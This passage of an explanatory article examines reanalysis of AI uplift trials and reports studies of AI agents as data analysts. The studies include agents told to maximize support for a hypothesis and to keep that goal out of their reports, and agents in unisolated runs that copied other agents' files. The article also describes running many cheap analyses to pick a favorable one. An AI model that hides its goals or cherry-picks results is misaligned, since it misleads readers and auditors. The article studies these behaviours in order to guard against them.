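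| Comparison with the original study | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or an inconclusive result | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

In METR's trial, the unexplained variation in log time had a standard deviation of about 0.63, so under the narrow tolerance a reanalysis would count as the same result only if it gave a slowdown between about 15% and 23%. The wide tolerance would accept anything from about 5% to 35%, which includes nearly all of METR's own checks.

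These are percentages of reanalyses, not studies. If every study had five reanalysts, an overall agreement rate of 74% could mean that all five agreed in 74% of the studies and none agreed in the rest, or that at least one dissented in every study. Reversals were rare either way. Most disagreement was about whether the data showed an effect at all, which is also the weak point of METR's result.

### How the finance pipeline works

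Gao and Xiao's agents tested a planned grid for each paper instead of asking many analysts for one answer each. The 324 papers all reuse one of 13 natural experiments, such as a change in stock-trading rules. Each paper went through these steps:

1. An agent searched for the authors' data and code. If either was missing, agents rebuilt the data from the databases named in the paper. They could not test the treatment's effect while doing so.
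2. An agent reproduced the paper's main estimate. If the result was too far off, an auditor looked for errors in the data and code but could not try other specifications to get closer.
3. Another agent listed every analysis choice. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options in total.
4. A separate auditor rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, under written rules like those for defensible choices. It rejected 21% of the options.
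5. The same auditor picked the four to eight most important choices and crossed their remaining options. It also fixed the method for calculating p-values. The median grid had 192 specifications.
6. Only then did an agent estimate the grid, and another agent checked its code.

No agent checked its own work, and none could read published criticism of the paper. These rules limit the influence of prior knowledge of the results on the grid but can't eliminate it, because most of the papers were probably in the underlying models' training data.

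The agents estimated 62,409 specifications. In 306 of the 324 main claims, the reported effect had a definite sign. The table covers those 306 claims, though Gao and Xiao had to leave one or two out of some rows.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Main estimates reproduced | 128 of 305 (42%) |
| Average share of specifications with the published sign | 68% |
| Average share supported (published sign and p < 0.10) | 25% |
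| Median share supported | 15% |
| Claims that no specification supported | 71 of 304 (23%) |
| Claims that every specification supported | 12 of 306 (4%) |

An estimate counted as reproduced only if it had the same sign as the published estimate, was within about 25% of its size, and had a p-value of at most 0.10.

For comparison with the 25% figure, about 5% of specifications would pass on average if there were no effect, because requiring the right sign and p < 0.10 amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the 16 papers that claimed to find no effect, an average of 7% passed. The share was much higher for the other claims, but this comparison overstates the support for them, because researchers and journals favor significant results and the agents reused much of the same data.

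### Substitute data and agent error

A claim can fail in this pipeline because it is fragile, because the agents had different data, or because they made a mistake.

Data problems probably explain many of the failures to reproduce an estimate. The agents reproduced 15 of the 18 claims (83%) for which they found the authors' data or code, but only 39% of the others. They had to substitute another source for at least one input in 77 papers, and they reproduced 33% of those claims, compared with 45% when they could use the original sources. Even the original databases had changed since the authors used them. In 87% of the failed reproductions where both sample sizes were available, the two differed by more than 1%.

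Failed reproductions also lower the average share supported, which was 41% for the reproduced claims and 14% for the rest. If rebuilding the data caused all the failures, and the failed claims were as robust as the others, the overall average would be 41% instead of 25%. That estimate is probably too high, because a claim had to be statistically significant in the rebuilt data to count as reproduced.

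In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao largely ruled out this explanation by applying a similar pipeline to ten papers from a management journal that came with replication packages. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten, but in seven, at most 30% of the valid specifications kept the published sign and p < 0.05. In five, the original authors had explicitly told readers that their results were robust in ways their own data didn't support. These results show that claims can fail such a test even when the data are right, though ten papers from one journal can't establish a general rate.

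Agent error is harder to rule out. In the finance study, the first round of code audits found critical errors in 49 of the 324 papers. The agents fixed them all, but 108 less severe problems remained, including 14 that could change estimates. Gao and Xiao also ran each paper only once, so they don't know how much the grid would change if other agents built it.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience data. Grades on more than 20% of subtasks changed by at least one step between repeated runs, and about 5% moved by three steps, the distance between a match and an incorrect answer. The agents' code usually ran, so a check for crashes would have missed most of the errors.

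### Why these rates don't carry over to uplift trials

More than a quarter of the defensible analyses of an uplift trial might support its claim, because a randomized trial creates a comparison group by design, while most of the finance papers had to construct one from observational data.

Randomization doesn't guarantee robustness, though. The sample includes 39 claims based on the Reg SHO pilot, in which US regulators changed short-selling rules for a randomly chosen set of stocks. The average share supported for these claims was only 21%, probably because many of the papers studied remote consequences. The rule change directly affected short selling, which may have affected share prices and, in turn, corporate investment. Across all the experiments, the average share was 65% for direct effects and 22% for effects at least three steps away. An uplift trial might do better because it usually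 measures a direct effect, the performance of the person who has the AI, but only eight finance claims were about direct effects.

By contrast, the small size of uplift trials lowers the share of specifications that support an effect. With 16 developers, or nine successes among 153 novices, many specifications will fall short of significance even if AI has a real effect. An AI developer claiming no dangerous uplift would hope for a low share, so the figure would have the opposite meaning.

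The importance of how the outcome is defined may carry over to AI uplift studies better than the rates do. Among the finance papers where any choice mattered, the definition of the outcome was the most influential choice in 21%, more than any other type of choice. Treatment of outliers was the most influential in only 3%. In Active Site's biology trial, too, the choice of outcome changed the estimate far more than the choice of participants to analyze.

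### Disagreement among AI analysts

AI agents can also serve as many independent analysts. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with three datasets, one of them from METR's developer trial. They fixed the estimand in advance, which for METR's data was the geometric mean ratio of working times, allowing for differences between developers. Agents based on four language models then analyzed the data independently and decided whether it supported the hypothesis that AI increased completion time.

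The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. One group received neutral instructions, a second was told that the hypothesis was probably false, and a third was told that it was probably true. A fourth group had to search for the most supportive analysis that was still defensible. A fifth had to maximize support for the hypothesis by any means and keep this goal out of the report. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious flaws.

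| Instruction | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Search for supporting analyses | 53% |
| Maximize support and don't mention it | 57% |

Across 4,946 runs, telling agents to search for support changed their conclusions much more than stating a belief, which had only a modest effect. The share of agents that called the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical and most aggressive instructions, depending on the dataset. The gap was largest for METR's data, which makes sense given how fragile the statistical significance of METR's result is. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

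Beliefs may matter more in other settings. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, although nobody had asked them for a particular result. The questions came from political science, public health, psychology and biology. Differences in the models, prompts and questions could explain why the effect was stronger there. Telling an AI assistant "we expect this to show a speedup" might influence its analysis.

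Prompts can also change the written conclusion even when the estimates stay nearly the same. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each analyzed the same social-policy question 20 times. When the prompt told them to select the defensible result closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely moved, but nearly all its conclusions became supportive. The number of its conclusions that cited a decision rule set in advance fell from 10 to 2. Codex's supportive conclusions rose only from 3 to 5.

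Agents disagree even without such pressure, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found for a single task on one dataset. The pilot experiment in *When AI Analysts Disagree* helps explain why. In it, 150 Claude Code agents used ten years of trading data for a stock-market fund to estimate how several features of the market had changed. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this spread came from the choice between counting shares and counting dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. Shares and dollars measure different things, so a more precise question would have removed most of the disagreement.

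Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of the agents' results almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply once the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, mostly because they copied them. In early test runs without proper isolation, agents found and copied other agents' files. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence if they have seen one another's work. The 150 agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so they may agree because they overlooked the same alternatives.

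### A favorable result for a few dollars

The pilot's 450 runs cost $1,558, or about $3.50 each. At that price, almost anyone can keep running analyses until one gives the answer they want.

Suppose that 25% of the defensible specifications support a vendor's productivity claim, and that each run picks a specification at random. Ten runs cost about $35 and have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of producing at least one analysis that supports the claim. If only 5% of the specifications support it, 60 runs cost about $210 and have a 95% chance. The vendor can then publish the favorable analysis with clean code and a sensible explanation for every choice.

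A developer that wants to show its model is safe could look for an analysis in which the uplift isn't significant. A critic could look for a single specification that makes a sound study seem fragile.

An auditor that reads one analysis can find errors in it, but can't tell that it was picked as the best of 60 analyses. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's competence from whether the evidence determined the conclusion. Code audits mainly test competence. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected many of the runs that searched for support, but it had a complete record of each run, including the instructions. Readers of a published report usually have neither the complete record nor the instructions.

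They argue that researchers should publish their prompts along with their code and data. Published prompts would reveal an instruction to search for support, but not the unfavorable runs that someone deleted. To prevent such omissions, an outside party needs to either run the analyses or control the data and log every run. That party should also hold a dated copy of the grid and the decision rule, because someone could otherwise write a new "plan" after each disappointing result.

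Showing readers several results also keeps them from relying too much on one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people for their beliefs about a question before and after they saw AI-generated analyses. People who saw only one analysis, chosen for its extreme result, moved too far toward it. Those who also saw alternatives relied on it less and finished closer to the median of the multiverse, though the median isn't necessarily the right answer. Few participants thought of specific alternatives on their own, and showing nine results was little better than showing three. A company that shows only its most favorable analysis can therefore expect readers to accept it without question.

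AI agents can also test whether a study's description of its methods leaves out details that affect the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one team from the soccer study and let them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the missing details had little effect on the result.

### What an uplift study should release

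Independent reanalysis requires the original data. Without the study's materials, a reanalyst can't easily tell whether a claim is fragile or the dataset was rebuilt badly. Several uplift studies have released enough for some reanalysis, but even the better releases have gaps.

| Release | Details needed | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level data | One row per task or attempt, with a coded participant ID, times and each grader's scores | Other averages, and intervals that allow for repeated work by the same person |
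| Assignment | The arm, the date and any blocks used in the randomization | A permutation test that follows the original design |
| Exclusions | Every person or task removed, the reason, and whether the team knew the arm | Analysis of everyone randomized |
| Dropouts | When each person left, results up to then, and separate codes for "failed", "not attempted" and "not graded" | Worst-case and trimming bounds |
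| Model versions | Exact models and dates, tools, safeguards and training given to users | A precise description of the treatment |
| Scoring rules | The rubric, pass marks and dated changes | Rescoring under the old and new rules |
| Analysis plan | A dated copy, with later changes marked | Separation of planned analyses from later ones |

Anyone reanalyzing METR's released data may have to guess what some of the zero review times mean and which tasks METR randomized in blocks.

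For reanalysis by agents, *Neurodata Without Boredom* recommends that a data release include working code that loads and analyzes the data, along with a few expected values to check against. An agent that finds 240 tasks instead of 246 can then look for the mistake before it estimates anything.

### Two reporting standards

Two recent standards cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should disclose when they test a model on chemical and biological benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials that measure AI's effect on people.

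| | STREAM | Trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of the model itself | Randomized trials with human participants |
| Contents | 28 criteria for reporting | 33 guidelines for design, analysis and reporting |
| Data | At least one example question and answer, plus summary scores | Participant-level data, code and study materials in a public repository |
| Advance plan | What results would change the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand | A public protocol and analysis plan, with all changes reported |
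| Alternative analyses | Results under other test conditions | Robustness checks by the team, and ideally reanalysis by others |

STREAM's 28 criteria don't cover uplift trials, but McCaslin and colleagues include an appendix of provisional advice on reporting these trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. They suggest that developers report how they recruited participants, how they monitored for cheating, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what effects the study was too small to detect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded developers' reports against STREAM and left out uplift trials. A developer could therefore score well while revealing little about the trial that mattered most to its decision.

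The trial guidelines are a better match. They describe four levels of openness: disclosing what the team did, sharing the materials, having someone independent verify them, and having others repeat the work, which includes reanalysis with different defensible choices. The guidelines tie the strength of a causal claim to how much others have been able to check. They are still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

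The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which guards against false discoveries but could backfire for dangerous capabilities. A trial would need about 70% more participants than at p < 0.05 to have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. If a developer adopted the threshold without enlarging its trial, it would find "no significant uplift" more often. The guidelines also suggest equivalence tests for claims of little or no effect, and a safety claim should use one, with the largest acceptable uplift stated in advance.

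### Reanalysis when the data are hazardous

A public repository suits most productivity trials, but the detailed scoring rubric from a biology trial, and the participants' chat logs and written protocols, could help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is a sensible minimum, but a statement that someone has seen the evidence doesn't show how the result changes under other analyses.

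Controlled access could go further:

1. The developer publishes the harmless columns, such as the arm, total score, attendance and model version for each coded participant.
2. An independent host keeps the chat logs, protocols and full rubric on a secure system.
3. Reanalysts whom the developer didn't choose register an estimand, a margin and a grid before they get access.
4. They run the grid on the host's system, which logs every analysis. Any AI agents they use have no internet connection.
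5. The host removes hazardous details from the output and publishes all the estimates, including unfavorable ones.

The host would need biological and statistical expertise, and its funding should not depend on the developer's approval. Colleagues might recognize someone in a group of ten from their background and attendance. The host could withhold those columns too, but that would limit what the public can check.

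Controlled access should cover as little as possible. A list of participants' arms and total scores would rarely help anyone make a weapon, but it is enough to check the headline estimate, its interval and the effect of dropping one participant. A developer that withholds even those figures should explain what harm releasing them could do.
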